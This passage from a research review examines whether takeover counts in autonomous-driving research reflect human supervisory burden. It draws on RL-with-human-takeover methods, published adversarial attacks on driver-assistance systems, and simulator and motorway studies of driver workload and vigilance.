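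The table lists the ratings alongside the share of training steps in which the human drove. The figures come from two tasks, one in MetaDrive, the simulator used for HACO and HAIM-DRL, and one in the CARLA simulator.

| Method | Rating (5 = most relaxed) | Human share, MetaDrive, as published | Human share, MetaDrive, live training only (estimate) | Human share, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 4.7 | 37% | 37% | 28% |
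| IWR | 4.5 | 79% | 39% | 24% |
| HG-DAgger | 3.2 | 76% | 43% | 28% |
| HACO | 2.3 | 48% | 48% | 20% |

The published MetaDrive totals for IWR and HG-DAgger probably include 30,000 steps of human driving recorded in advance, since Li and colleagues used that many to start the same two methods. The fourth column leaves those steps out, and there stress rises steadily with the human's share of the driving, as the inference from takeovers to burden would predict. In the published figures, takeovers and stress seem to have little to do with each other. People drove for 79% of the steps with IWR and felt relaxed, but drove for only 48% with HACO and found it the most stressful of the four methods. Without the recorded steps, the human's share is larger with HACO than with IWR.

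The CARLA figures support the opposite conclusion, since HACO needed the least human driving there. Each student gave each method a single rating for all tasks, so the ratings can't be used to identify which task caused the stress. The study had five students and one or a few runs per method, which is too little data to settle the question.

The students' comments are more informative than the ratings. HACO's policy includes some randomness to help it explore, and the cars it trained tended to jitter and swerve. Students found it hard to respond when a car suddenly headed for the side of the road. Peng and colleagues removed the randomness from PVP because noisy actions were tiring to monitor and correct. Some of the stress of supervising HACO may reflect a badly trained car, since it reached its destination in only 14% of test drives after training by keyboard. But an unpredictable car also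 makes the supervisor watch more closely between takeovers.

### How RAIL responds to an attack

Wasif and colleagues set out to reduce takeovers when something interferes with the car. RAIL first calculates a risk score from three cues, each between 0 and 1. The steering cue rises when the car follows a different curve from the one it planned. The proximity cue rises as the *time-to-collision* falls, meaning the seconds until impact if nothing changes speed. The sensor cue rises when the readings from the car's LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances, look unlike those from normal driving. RAIL combines them as follows:

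risk score = 1 − (1 − 0.3 × steering) × (1 − 0.4 × proximity) × (1 − 0.3 × sensor)

With cues of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.73 × 0.92 × 0.97, or about 0.35. This is above RAIL's threshold of 0.3, so RAIL intervenes. Wasif and colleagues intend a single strong warning to be enough, but with these weights only the proximity cue can pass the threshold by itself. The steering and sensor cues reach 0.3 at most, so each needs at least a small contribution from another cue.

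Once the score passes the threshold, RAIL chooses a safeguard, such as a limit on steering, extra braking or a cap on speed. It then blends the safeguard's command with the policy's:

final command = (1 − α) × policy's command + α × safeguard's command

The weight α grows from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. If the policy's steering command is 0.6, the safeguard's is 0.1 and α is 0.5, the car steers at 0.35. The human can override the result at any time.

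RAIL learns from experience which safeguard to use. It scores each one for the current mix of cues, then picks one at random, favouring higher scores. Three safeguards with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would have a 67%, 24% and 9% chance of being picked. After using a safeguard, RAIL records a success if no takeover follows within a set time, and subtracts a small penalty for how much the safeguard changed the command. A good result makes the same choice more likely when similar cues recur.

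Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL, the two older systems, and PPO (a standard method that learns without a human) under corrupted control commands and under false LiDAR readings.

| System | Success, corrupted commands | DRA | ASR | Success, false LiDAR | DRA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| HACO | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| HAIM-DRL | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
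| RAIL | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

RAIL's DRA is half of HAIM-DRL's when the commands are corrupted and less than a fifth of it when the LiDAR readings are false. RAIL also finishes more drives, but only by 3 to 6 percentage points. Part of its advantage under corrupted commands comes from the set-up, because the false offsets enter before RAIL's safeguards act and the safeguards can correct them. The older systems have no such safeguards. The comparison fairly tests whether the safeguards help, but it doesn't show that RAIL's policy drives better.

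### Who took over, and what RAIL learned to avoid

Wasif and colleagues conclude that RAIL lowers the operator's burden, but they don't say who the operator was. DRA requires somebody or something to take over during the test drives. Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tested their cars without a supervisor, and PPO doesn't include a role for one, yet all three systems have a DRA. A person may have supervised every test, which would have taken up to 22 hours, with 100 drives of up to 100 seconds for each system and attack. That is feasible, but a paper would normally mention it.

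A software rule could also have determined when a human would have stepped in. *AURA* describes such a rule. Its simulation triggers a takeover when more than 10% of the robot's predicted path overlaps with obstacles or other ground it can't cross, or when an AI model judges that the robot is departing from its instructions. This approach is consistent and easy to apply, but because no person does any work, the takeover rate measures only how often the robot meets the rule's conditions. If RAIL's takeovers came from a rule based on time-to-collision, for example, its safeguards would have been responding to nearly the same signal that triggered the takeovers.

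The way RAIL learns makes its DRA even harder to interpret. Its safeguards are rewarded when no takeover follows, and Wasif and colleagues then judge the system by how often takeovers occur. Safeguards can also earn this reward in ways other than better driving. Suppose an attack pushes the steering to the left and a safeguard cancels half of the push. The car then drifts slowly, and a supervisor who would have reacted to a sudden swerve may wait. As described, the rule would also count a crash as a success if it happened before anyone took over. Policy training penalises both crashes and takeovers, which should limit the damage, but the rule for choosing safeguards includes no crash penalty.

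The penalty for changing the command keeps RAIL from overusing its safeguards. When Wasif and colleagues removed it, average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h and the share of successful drives in ordinary traffic fell from 85% to 74%, while safety violations fell slightly. A slow, hesitant car is easy to supervise for the same reason as HACO's stationary one. Wasif and colleagues give no DRA for this version or any other with a part removed, so it's unclear which part of RAIL reduced takeovers.

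Without a workload measurement, DRA is the only evidence of whether RAIL's supervisor had an easier time, and RAIL learned to reduce takeovers.

### Figures that don't fit together

In the attack results, several pairs of success rate and ASR add up to more than 1, which is impossible. Under corrupted commands, the sums are 1.33 for HACO, 1.27 for HAIM-DRL and 1.02 for RAIL itself. Under false LiDAR readings, HACO's sum is 1.03. Rounding could account for an excess of 0.01 at most.

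For ordinary driving, the table seems to compare RAIL's new results with older ones from a different set-up. Wasif and colleagues write that the older systems ran with the same sensor inputs, limits on commands and training budget as RAIL. But the disturbance rates, average returns, violations and success rates for those systems match the ones Huang and colleagues had published, down to the last digit, and so does the row for the human expert. Huang and colleagues used 240 LiDAR distance readings, and RAIL uses 72.

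The mismatch also appears in the violation counts. Wasif and colleagues end a drive at the first collision, but they report 4.18 violations per drive for GAIL, a method that learns by imitating recorded human driving. Huang and colleagues, who count each collision as a violation, report the same figure for GAIL.

Even taken at face value, the results for ordinary driving show no clear lead for RAIL over HAIM-DRL. Both succeed in 85% of drives, with 0.75 violations per drive for RAIL and 0.76 for HAIM-DRL. In CARLA, RAIL completes slightly more drives (41% against 38%) but has more violations per drive (12.38 against 11.25).

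The earlier papers included no attacks, so the attack results can't come from them. Wasif and colleagues don't report how many drives were attacked or how much these results varied between runs. If there were 100 drives for each attack, RAIL's DRA of 0.03 would be based on three takeovers. A repeat by another laboratory would help, but as of December 2026 no later study appears to report DRA.

### Fewer takeovers, smoother driving and safety

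Among the trained policies, GAIL has the lowest disturbance rate, 0.001, but it also has 4.18 violations per drive and reaches its destination in 3% of drives. Huang and colleagues explain that the imitation methods cause little disturbance because their cars barely move forward. A car that makes little progress rarely needs to brake hard, so a low disturbance rate is evidence of safety only if the car also completes its journeys.

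HACO and HAIM-DRL complete their journeys about equally often, which makes them a better comparison. HACO's disturbance rate is 0.038 and HAIM-DRL's is 0.0023, a sixteenfold difference, yet their violations are almost equal at 0.78 and 0.76 per drive. The disturbance rates may actually differ only about 1.7-fold, because Huang and colleagues also give a rate of 0.023 for HAIM-DRL, which is closer to the rate of around 0.02 in their description of the training. With either figure, smoother driving did not bring noticeably fewer collisions.

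Choosing a policy by its low DRA can similarly favor one that usually fails to complete its drives. PPO has a lower DRA than HACO under both attacks, but it completes far fewer drives, 23% against 58% when the commands are corrupted.

RAIL does better than the others on all three measures, so its low DRA is accompanied by fewer crashes. If DRA and ASR describe the same drives, the share of drives that crashed without any takeover must be at least ASR minus DRA. With false LiDAR readings, that minimum is 0.08 for RAIL, 0.05 for HACO, 0.03 for HAIM-DRL and 0.02 for PPO. At least 8 of every 11 RAIL crashes would then have happened without a takeover, compared with at least 3 of every 20 for HAIM-DRL. The real shares could be higher for any of the systems.

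Peng and colleagues provide a formula that shows why it matters what brought the takeovers down. They prove a limit on how often the car does something its human doesn't want, counting later steps for less:

unwanted actions ≤ (κ + ε × ψ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here ψ is the share of steps under human control. As in the limit from Huang and colleagues, κ stands for missed takeovers, ε for the human's own errors and γ for the discount factor. If κ is 0.001, ε is 0.01, ψ is 0.4 and γ is 0.99, the limit is 0.5. If the car improves enough to halve ψ while κ stays the same, the limit falls to 0.3. If ψ halves because the supervisor has stopped noticing some of the car's errors, and κ rises to 0.004, the limit rises to 0.6. The takeover record would show the same fall in both cases. Peng and colleagues also assume a small κ without measuring it, because they suppose that the human stays attentive throughout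 the training.

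## Whether drivers take over in time when a system is attacked

Huang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues assume that a supervisor seldom misses a takeover that is needed. An attack strains this assumption, because the car may go wrong within a second or two and without any warning. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, divide such an episode into stages. The attack begins, the driver notices that something is wrong, starts to act and finishes correcting the car. The takeover succeeds only if

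time to notice + reaction time + time to correct < time to hazard

where the time to hazard runs from the start of the attack until the car is in a dangerous position, such as outside its lane.

Some researchers simulate both the driver and the car, so they choose what the driver notices and how fast the driver reacts. Others observe people in a driving simulator. The results differ enough that the two kinds of study should be considered separately.

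### Simulations with a modelled driver

The simplest way to model whether a driver takes over in time is to assume a fixed reaction time. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) corrupted the camera image that a lane-centring system uses to steer. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of drivers' average reaction time to a road hazard. Across 80 recorded driving scenes, the car left its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average, so a typical driver who noticed at once would still have reacted too late. In a test with a real Toyota at 28 mph, false lane readings steered the car into cardboard boxes in all ten runs. The collision warning sounded in five of them, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

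Sato and colleagues also ran a user study, which supported their view that the altered road surface looks ordinary from the driver's seat. This matters less than it may seem, because a driver can correct a drift without knowing its cause, as with the faulty brake caliper.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the deadline with a simulated driver who takes over. They tested openpilot, open-source driver assistance software that people can install in many cars, and corrupted its acceleration, braking and steering commands. The simulated driver notices any system warning, and any command or speed outside set limits, even if it lasts only a hundredth of a second. The driver acts 2.5 seconds later and the attack stops then, which is generous to the driver.

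The driver averted the original hazard in 200 of the 240 runs with false acceleration. But the hard braking created a new hazard in 160 runs, for example by leaving the car stationary in its lane, where another vehicle could hit it from behind. Accidents fell by half, to 120. When the steering commands were false, the car reached a hazard in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, and the driver prevented none of these hazards.

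In another 1,440 runs, the false commands stayed within the limits that the simulated driver checks. Hazards occurred in 83% of these runs and accidents in 45%, and the driver prevented only one hazard. False acceleration took an average of 5 seconds to produce a hazard, twice the driver's reaction time, so the driver sometimes had time to react but didn't notice anything. The software raised an alert in only four runs. If the driver took over only in those four, DRA would be 0.003 and ASR about 0.45.

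This result depends heavily on the list of things the simulated driver can notice. A real driver might see the gap to the car ahead shrinking even though every command is within its limits. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, uses a longer list. Its simulated driver brakes after a collision warning, unexpected acceleration, speeding, a vehicle cutting in, or a gap shorter than about one car length. The driver steers back to the middle of the lane after a lane departure warning, or when the car comes within half a metre of the line.

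Chen and colleagues corrupted openpilot's camera-based estimates of the distance to the car ahead, the curve to follow, or both. They ran 120 simulated drives for each type of attack, in which openpilot approached slower traffic at 50 mph. Without a driver or any other safeguard, every drive ended in an accident. The table gives the share of accidents that each combination prevented, assuming a driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds. "Command limits" are checks that block extreme acceleration and braking commands.

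| Safeguards | False distance | False curve | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Automatic braking alone, using the corrupted data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Automatic braking alone, with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, command limits, and automatic braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Automatic braking with its own sensor prevented every accident when an attack falsified the distance to the vehicle ahead. It prevented only 41% of accidents when the attack falsified the curve of the road, because braking cannot correct the steering. In those cases, the car happened to speed towards the vehicle ahead and braked before it left the lane.

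The driver alone did slightly better against the false curve than against the false distance, so sideways errors were not harder for the driver in every respect. But there was no reliable backup for sideways errors, which also leave very little room. If the driver notices the problem half a metre from the line and needs 2.5 seconds to react, any drift faster than 0.2 metres per second takes the car over the line before the driver reacts. A car closing on another at 20 mph loses 22 metres of the gap in the same time, but the gap is often longer than that.

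Reaction time made the largest difference when the curve was false. Chen and colleagues repeated the driver-only runs with reaction times from 1.0 to 3.5 seconds. Over that range, the share of accidents prevented fell from 78% to 40% with a false curve, from 53% to 42% with a false distance, and from 71% to 53% when both were false. The figures for reaction times in between rise and fall slightly, but each is based on 120 drives, so chance alone would typically shift it by 4 or 5 percentage points.

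The table shows that when both inputs were false, the driver prevented 69% of accidents alone but only 52% with the other safeguards switched on. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to automatic braking, which has priority and can override the driver's steering. That can't be the whole explanation, because the driver and the command limits prevented only 38% without automatic braking.

The driver model also reacts to ordinary driving. In four of the six traffic situations, openpilot came within half a metre of a lane line without being attacked, which would presumably make the simulated driver steer. A takeover during an attack may therefore not be caused by the attack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules may not represent how people behave in an emergency. Their simulated driver is always watching and acts on everything it notices.

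### Experiments with people

Ban and Jeon (2025), in *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*, tested 45 people at Virginia Tech in a simulated Level 4 car. One group of 15 had nothing else to do, another typed on a laptop, and the rest typed while playing a word game aloud. After about two minutes, a beep sounded and the car's central screen displayed a message reflecting corrupted information, such as a false speed reading or a changed destination. The car continued to drive normally, and participants responded by pressing a pedal.

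| Group | Average response time | Overall workload (NASA Task Load Index) | Score on questions about the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other task | 3.8 s | 32 | 84% |
| Typing | 4.6 s | 42 | 29% |
| Typing and word game | 4.6 s | 41 | 30% |

Every participant pressed the pedal, so DRA would be 1 in all three groups if each press counted as a takeover. But the groups that were typing reported a workload about 10 points higher and knew far less about the road.

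The eye-tracking results are less clear. After the alert, people with two tasks spent more time looking at the laptop, and less at the screen with the message, than those who were only typing. For the period before the alert, the results section and the discussion contradict each other about which group looked most at the car's screen. The workload figures are also inconsistent. Ban and Jeon conclude that safety-related attacks required more effort, but the average effort score for those attacks is 33 in one table, while the group scores in another average 42.5.

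The response times are longer than the 2.5 seconds used in the driver models, even for people with no other task. They include the time to read a message of about 25 words, but pressing a pedal is much simpler than regaining control of a swerving car. An alert also means drivers don't have to notice the attack themselves, which is the hardest part of responding to many attacks.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, studied conditional automation in a driving simulator at Penn State. The type of attack and whether the system explained what was happening varied between participants, while each participant experienced different levels of automation reliability. Preliminary results suggest that explanations improved drivers' understanding of the situation more for some attacks than for others. The takeover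 rate under one attack may therefore be a poor guide to the rate under another, even with the same car and display.

*Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks* (Aliebrahimi, 2022) tests driver assistance, unlike the previous two experiments. Twenty people at Colorado State University each took four simulated drives of about four minutes in a Level 2 car. They knew they had to monitor the road and take over if necessary, but not that the experiment was about attacks. Each drive included a different attack, in random order.

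| What was corrupted | Noticed it (of 20) | Stopped the car (of 20) | Noticed it but did not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward view and sensors, by a bright light | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| A stop sign, which the car failed to recognise | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| The instrument panel, which kept going dark | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Traffic lights, which changed every two seconds | 19 | 14 | 6 |

Participants noticed the attack in 72 of the 80 drives but stopped the car in only 37. They braked without stopping in eight and changed lanes in one. In the remaining 34 they did nothing, and Aliebrahimi attributes nine crashes to this lack of response.

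In the bright-light drive, the light flashed for about 30 seconds before the car would have hit a person in the road. That is twelve times the reaction time in the driver models, yet seven people who had noticed the light did not stop. Aliebrahimi thinks they trusted the automation too much. A model in which drivers act on everything they notice would have predicted that these seven would stop. The sequence described by Zhou and colleagues has no stage where the driver decides whether to act.

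Drivers can also respond correctly without noticing the attack. Three people overlooked the stickers on the stop sign but saw that the car wasn't going to stop and stopped it themselves.

The dark instrument panel may not have called for a takeover, since the car was still driving normally and stopping in traffic has its own risks. Aliebrahimi treats a complete stop as the safest response to every attack, because the car can no longer be trusted. But a driver who kept watching and let the car continue may have made a reasonable choice.

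The share of participants who noticed is probably higher than it would be in everyday driving. After each drive, participants answered a multiple-choice question about anything unusual, and the correct answer was one of the options. The question could have reminded them of what happened and made them more watchful in later drives. The sample was also small, and all the participants came from one region.

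Ban and Jeon describe another Level 2 experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues (2023) exposed drivers to false sirens, false dashboard warnings and unintended lane changes. Drivers who received clear warnings looked at the road more and braked sooner, while some who received no warning responded late or not at all. In a Level 3 experiment by Payre and colleagues (2023), a ransom demand appeared on the car's screen, and some drivers looked at it for more than 12 seconds, which suggests that even an attack everyone notices can delay a takeover by drawing the driver's attention away from the road.

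Training and warnings seem to help only in part. In *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*, Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024) divided 32 young drivers into four groups of eight, which received training, warnings, both or neither. The drivers then faced a false siren, false dashboard signs and a car that weaved between lanes. In only some of these events did most drivers with training or warnings respond safely, for instance by slowing down or pulling over. Each event lasted two to four seconds, so a driver who needed 2.5 seconds to react might begin to brake after it had ended. Braking would still be sensible, since the driver can't know whether the car will swerve again, but it would come too late for the first swerve.

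An attack that gives no warning closely resembles a silent failure, in which the system misses a hazard and continues to operate normally. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put 48 people in a simulated, partially automated car that failed in this way, and compared augmented-reality displays meant to help them anticipate hazards. The study did not involve attacks, but a driver would have similar difficulty noticing an error caused by one.

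### DRA and the outcome of each drive

For the openpilot simulations, Chen and colleagues report both how often the simulated driver braked and how many accidents the safeguards prevented, so takeovers can be compared with outcomes. The table uses their figures for false distance readings.

| Safeguards | Drives in which the driver braked | Drives that ended in an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 66% | 60% |
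| Driver and command limits | 52% | 55% |
| The same, plus automatic braking that used the corrupted data | 43% | 49% |
| The same, plus automatic braking with its own sensor | 93% | 0% |

Someone who saw only the middle column would choose the car in the third row, which had an accident in half of its drives. In the safest version, the driver braked more than twice as often. Its collision warning presumably used the correct distance too, so it reached the driver in time. A better warning can therefore raise DRA while preventing accidents.

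The first row also shows how many takeovers failed. Drivers braked in 66% of the drives and steered in 3%, so they took over in 66% to 69%. Only 40% of all drives avoided an accident, so in at least 26% the driver took over and the car still had an accident. In another 31% to 34%, the driver never took over.

A different problem with the Colorado results is that DRA depends on which responses count as a takeover. It is 0.46 if only complete stops count, and 0.58 if braking and changing lanes count too. Even at 0.58, 34 drives had no takeover, and at most nine of those ended in a crash. Some of the other 25 may have been near misses, and in some the instrument panel was dark but nothing dangerous happened.

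Each drive in which the system is attacked belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the driver took over and whether the car crashed or left the road.

| | No crash | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | *a* | *b* |
| No takeover | *d* | *c* |

If the letters are shares of all attacked drives, DRA is *a* + *b* and ASR is *b* + *c*. These two rates alone do not determine *b*, the share in which a takeover came too late or failed for another reason. For example, RAIL's DRA of 0.37 and ASR of 0.34 under corrupted commands are possible whether every crash followed a failed takeover or none did. Publishing *b* with the two rates would settle this, because readers could then calculate the other three shares.

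Even the full table would not show how close each drive came to a crash. A takeover two seconds before the hazard and one a tenth of a second before it both count towards *a*, although the second driver had almost no margin and probably a much worse fright. To distinguish them, a log would have to include when the attack began, when the driver first acted and when the car would otherwise have reached the hazard. A simulation can supply the last by repeating the drive without the driver.

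## Experiments that measure workload and readiness directly

Takeover logs, however precise, contain very little information about how hard a drive was, so researchers have to measure the driver. A simple experiment would have the same people supervise the same car on the same road for three half-hour drives, with no takeovers in one, three in another and ten in the third. If their workload rose steadily with the number of takeovers, the count would be a fair measure of burden.

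### Takeover counts and measured workload

Experiments of this kind seem to be very rare. The Penn State experiment on attacked cars varied the reliability of the automation, but its preliminary results concern how well drivers understood the situation. In *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had 37 drivers take over after a collision warning and fill in the NASA Task Load Index. They varied how early the warning came and what the driver had been doing beforehand (finding mistakes, chatting, texting or monitoring the car), rather than how often the driver had to take over.

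Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, varied drivers' workload and counted how often they switched the automation on. Each of 29 people drove an eight-minute simulated route six times with adaptive cruise control, which handles speed but not steering. In half of the drives, a voice read out sums such as 83 + 42 for the driver to solve. The sums had no significant effect on how often people switched cruise control on or how long they used it, so drives with different mental demands can produce similar counts.

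This is fairly weak evidence, because an experiment with 29 people could easily miss a modest effect and mental arithmetic is a different task from supervising a car. The controls were also unusual. The brake pedal did nothing while cruise control was on, so drivers had to press a button to switch it off, and few drivers would take over that way in a hurry.

There is a simple reason to expect only a loose link between takeovers and total workload, which is that takeovers fill so little of the drive. Suppose a driver takes over ten times in an hour, for ten seconds each time, and that a second of takeover is three times as demanding as a second of watching. Halving the number of takeovers would then reduce the hour's total demand by 2.6%. If watching became just 3% more demanding at the same time, the driver would be no better off. (Workload scores don't really add up second by second, so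 this is only a rough guide to the proportions.)

*AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) presents a questionnaire that scores the work of watching the system separately from the work of taking over. Seven of its 19 questions are about the takeover. The average takeover score from 25 people was 3.2 on a seven-point scale. The paper converts this to about 45 out of 100, though it would be 37 if the scale starts at 1. Two earlier experiments it cites had scores of 49 and 59. Takeovers therefore seem moderately demanding. Using the same questionnaire in drives with different numbers of takeovers could show whether watching becomes easier or harder as takeovers become rarer.

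### Workload on real motorways

Some of the best measurements of supervision come from a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 people who had never used driver assistance. The participants drove on two motorways near Salt Lake City, the straight, busy I-15 and the winding, mountainous I-80, with the system on and with it off. While driving, they pressed a button whenever a device on their forearm vibrated, which it did every three to five seconds. They then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks and repeated the test.

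| Average response time | I-15, first session | I-15, second session | I-80, first session | I-80, second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | 431 ms | 419 ms | 435 ms | 434 ms |
| Driver assistance on | 476 ms | 439 ms | 483 ms | 479 ms |
| Difference | 45 ms | 20 ms | 48 ms | 45 ms |

In a parked car, people took 354 milliseconds to respond to a vibration. In the first session on the I-15, driving by hand added 77 milliseconds and supervising the system added 122. People missed about 5% of the vibrations with the system on and about 3% with it off. The differences between having the system on and off were 0.17 standard deviations for response time, which is small, and 0.42 for missed vibrations, which is small to moderate. Both suggest more work with the system on.

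Strayer and colleagues conclude that drivers paid more attention to the road when the system was on, at least while it was new to them. Their brain recordings neither support nor rule this out. One signal that rises with mental effort and another that falls with visual engagement were about the same with the system on or off. The effort signal was higher when people were driving than when they were parked, but it may be too coarse to detect a smaller difference between driving with the system on and off.

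The response-time result is also less certain than the analysis suggests. The analysis uses about 58,000 vibrations but only 30 people, and it lets average response time vary from person to person while treating the effect of automation as the same for everyone. The difference in response time could well change with another 30 drivers.

After the weeks of commuting, drivers on the I-15 responded 37 milliseconds faster than before with the system on, and 12 milliseconds faster when driving by hand. Practice with the button presumably explains 12 milliseconds of the gain with the system on. The other 25 milliseconds could mean that supervision had become easier or that drivers were doing less of it, and Strayer and colleagues describe the change as a decrease in attention to driving. Almost nothing changed on the mountain road. A meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi, cited by Halin and colleagues,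 found no significant difference in workload between manual driving and driver assistance. Vasta and Biondi proposed that a reduction might appear only in experienced users or on long drives, which fits this pattern.

Cameras recorded the commutes. On the days when participants could choose, they had the system on for 124 of the 161 hours that the researchers analysed. This share did not change noticeably from week to week, and neither did the time people took to switch the system back on after a disengagement. But among drivers who received attention warnings, the warnings became more frequent. An engineer who had only a record of when the system was on or off might have assumed that drivers were supervising it as closely as before.

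However, the warnings are an imperfect measure of attention. Of the 30 people, 29 drove cars that gave a warning when they detected too little force on the steering wheel. Only the Cadillac checked the driver's eyes. Some people may have kept watching the road but learned that they could wait for the warning before touching the wheel. Texting also increased over the weeks, but it increased during manual driving too, so people may have become more relaxed as they got used to the car.

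In surveys, the same drivers reported that the system made driving less stressful and that they grew more comfortable letting their minds wander. A questionnaire about stress alone would have missed this second effect, which is a drawback.

### The effort of watching

*Vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, tends to decline the longer a person watches. Strayer and colleagues cite experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), who found that people are poor at spotting rare targets, and by Greenlee and colleagues (2018), who found the same weakness in driving tasks that need sustained attention.

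There are two competing explanations for why people lose attention while watching. One is that watching is hard work that gradually uses up a person's attention. The other, often called underload, is that there is too little to do and the mind drifts. Giving a driver a second task should make things worse under the first explanation but may help under the second.

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, July 2026), a simulator experiment, gives some support to underload. Its 38 participants supervised a car that drove itself until a recorded voice asked them to take control. In some drives they had no other task. In others they held a conversation or did a memory task, comparing each item they heard with the one two places earlier. After each takeover they filled in the NASA Task Load Index. The ratings below are for drives in which a pedestrian walked into the road.

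| Rating | Watching only | Watching with the memory task |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Effort | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Frustration | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Own performance (higher is better) | 6.1 | 7.9 |

Drivers rated the drive as easier when they also had a memory task to do. Azimi and colleagues suggest that drivers without the task were on edge, waiting for something to happen, and that the task gave them something to focus on. They also consider that drivers may have largely ignored the task and watched the road. That would make the two kinds of drive more alike, but it doesn't obviously explain why the one with the task felt easier.

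The physiological evidence is less convincing than the ratings. With the memory task, drivers' skin conductance jumped briefly about three fewer times per drive, down from 4.9, which would normally indicate that they were calmer. But the number of jumps per minute did not differ significantly, so the drives may have differed only in length. Drivers also gave each rating after a takeover, and someone jolted out of boredom by a pedestrian might remember the whole drive as more demanding than it was.

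Each of these drives contained one takeover request, so their takeover counts were identical, but people rated the effort more than 50% higher in some drives than in others.

Low workload can also be a bad sign. In an experiment with 48 drivers of a simulated automated car, *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation* reports that those who trusted the automation more had lower mental workload, but also paid less attention to the road and did worse on a detection task. In this simulator, worse detection accompanied less attention to driving, whereas on the Utah motorways it seemed to accompany more.

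### Reliable systems and drivers who don't act

*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes an experiment on how drivers respond when a car they have good reason to expect will handle everything fails to do so. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that seemed to have almost perfect driver assistance but was actually driven by a person hidden in the back seat. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, which the participants' car did nothing to avoid.

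Some drivers crashed into the object. Victor and colleagues (2018), who appear to have run the same experiment, put the share at 28%, which would be about 21 people. Some of those who crashed had their eyes on the object but were late to put their hands on the wheel or to steer, while others looked surprised and never reached for the wheel. They explained afterwards that they had expected the car to avoid the object. Only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed, and high-trust drivers generally steered later than the rest, which supports this explanation even though people who have just crashed may be looking for an excuse.

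The result casts doubt on the usual safeguards. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer any earlier, and a camera that tracks where drivers look would have classified some of them as attentive until impact.

Pipkorn then repeated the event with other systems. In the versions with conditional automation, the car issued a takeover request when it was either 18 or 9 seconds from the object, before the vehicle ahead moved aside.

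| System used for the first 30 minutes | Takeover request before the object appeared | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | No | 28% |
| Adaptive cruise control | No | 0% |
| Conditional automation, early request | Yes, at 18 seconds | 0% |
| Conditional automation, late request | Yes, at 9 seconds | 0% |

The drivers who received a request didn't crash, and neither did the drivers with cruise control, who received no request but had been steering the whole time. Both groups knew they were driving when the object appeared. The crashes happened with the only system that left room for doubt about who was driving.

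In the experiment, the researchers knew the object was there, but driver assistance can't give such a request for an object it has missed. All the participants worked for Volvo Cars, and the groups came from separate experiments, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Comparing these systems by takeovers would have reversed their ranking. Everyone with conditional automation took over. Drivers using driver assistance did not need to take over for 30 minutes, and then some failed to make the one takeover that was needed.

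A low takeover rate can also deprive drivers of practice. A driver whose car needs help twice a year is roughly as unpracticed at each takeover as at the first. *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions* (Papadimitriou, Athanasiadis et al., 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which drivers were on average one second faster the second time they took over. That is a large gain when the average takeover time is 2.7 seconds, although some of it may come from expecting another request soon after the first.

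In another of Pipkorn's experiments, however, the length of time without a takeover made little difference. Seventeen people drove through simulated roadworks with no automation beforehand, after a short period of it, and after a longer one. The takeover request came five or six seconds before the roadworks came into view. Nobody hit a cone, and people drove about as well after automation as they had by hand. Pipkorn points out that in many earlier simulator experiments the request came just as the hazard appeared, so drivers lost time getting their hands back on the wheel. This delay may partly explain what looked like lasting damage from automation.

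Whether a more reliable system is safer overall depends on two quantities:

missed takeovers per hour = failures per hour × share of failures that the driver misses

Suppose one system fails 100 times in 10,000 hours and its drivers miss 5% of the failures, or 5 takeovers. A better system fails only 10 times in the same period, but its drivers have come to rely on it and miss 28%, the share in the Swedish experiment, or 2.8 takeovers. The better system is still safer, and would be worse only if drivers of the first system missed fewer than 2.8% of its failures. Reduced readiness can therefore cancel much of the benefit of better software. The takeover rate would greatly overstate the improvement, because it would fall by more than 90% while missed takeovers fell by 44%.

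### Speed, quality and effort

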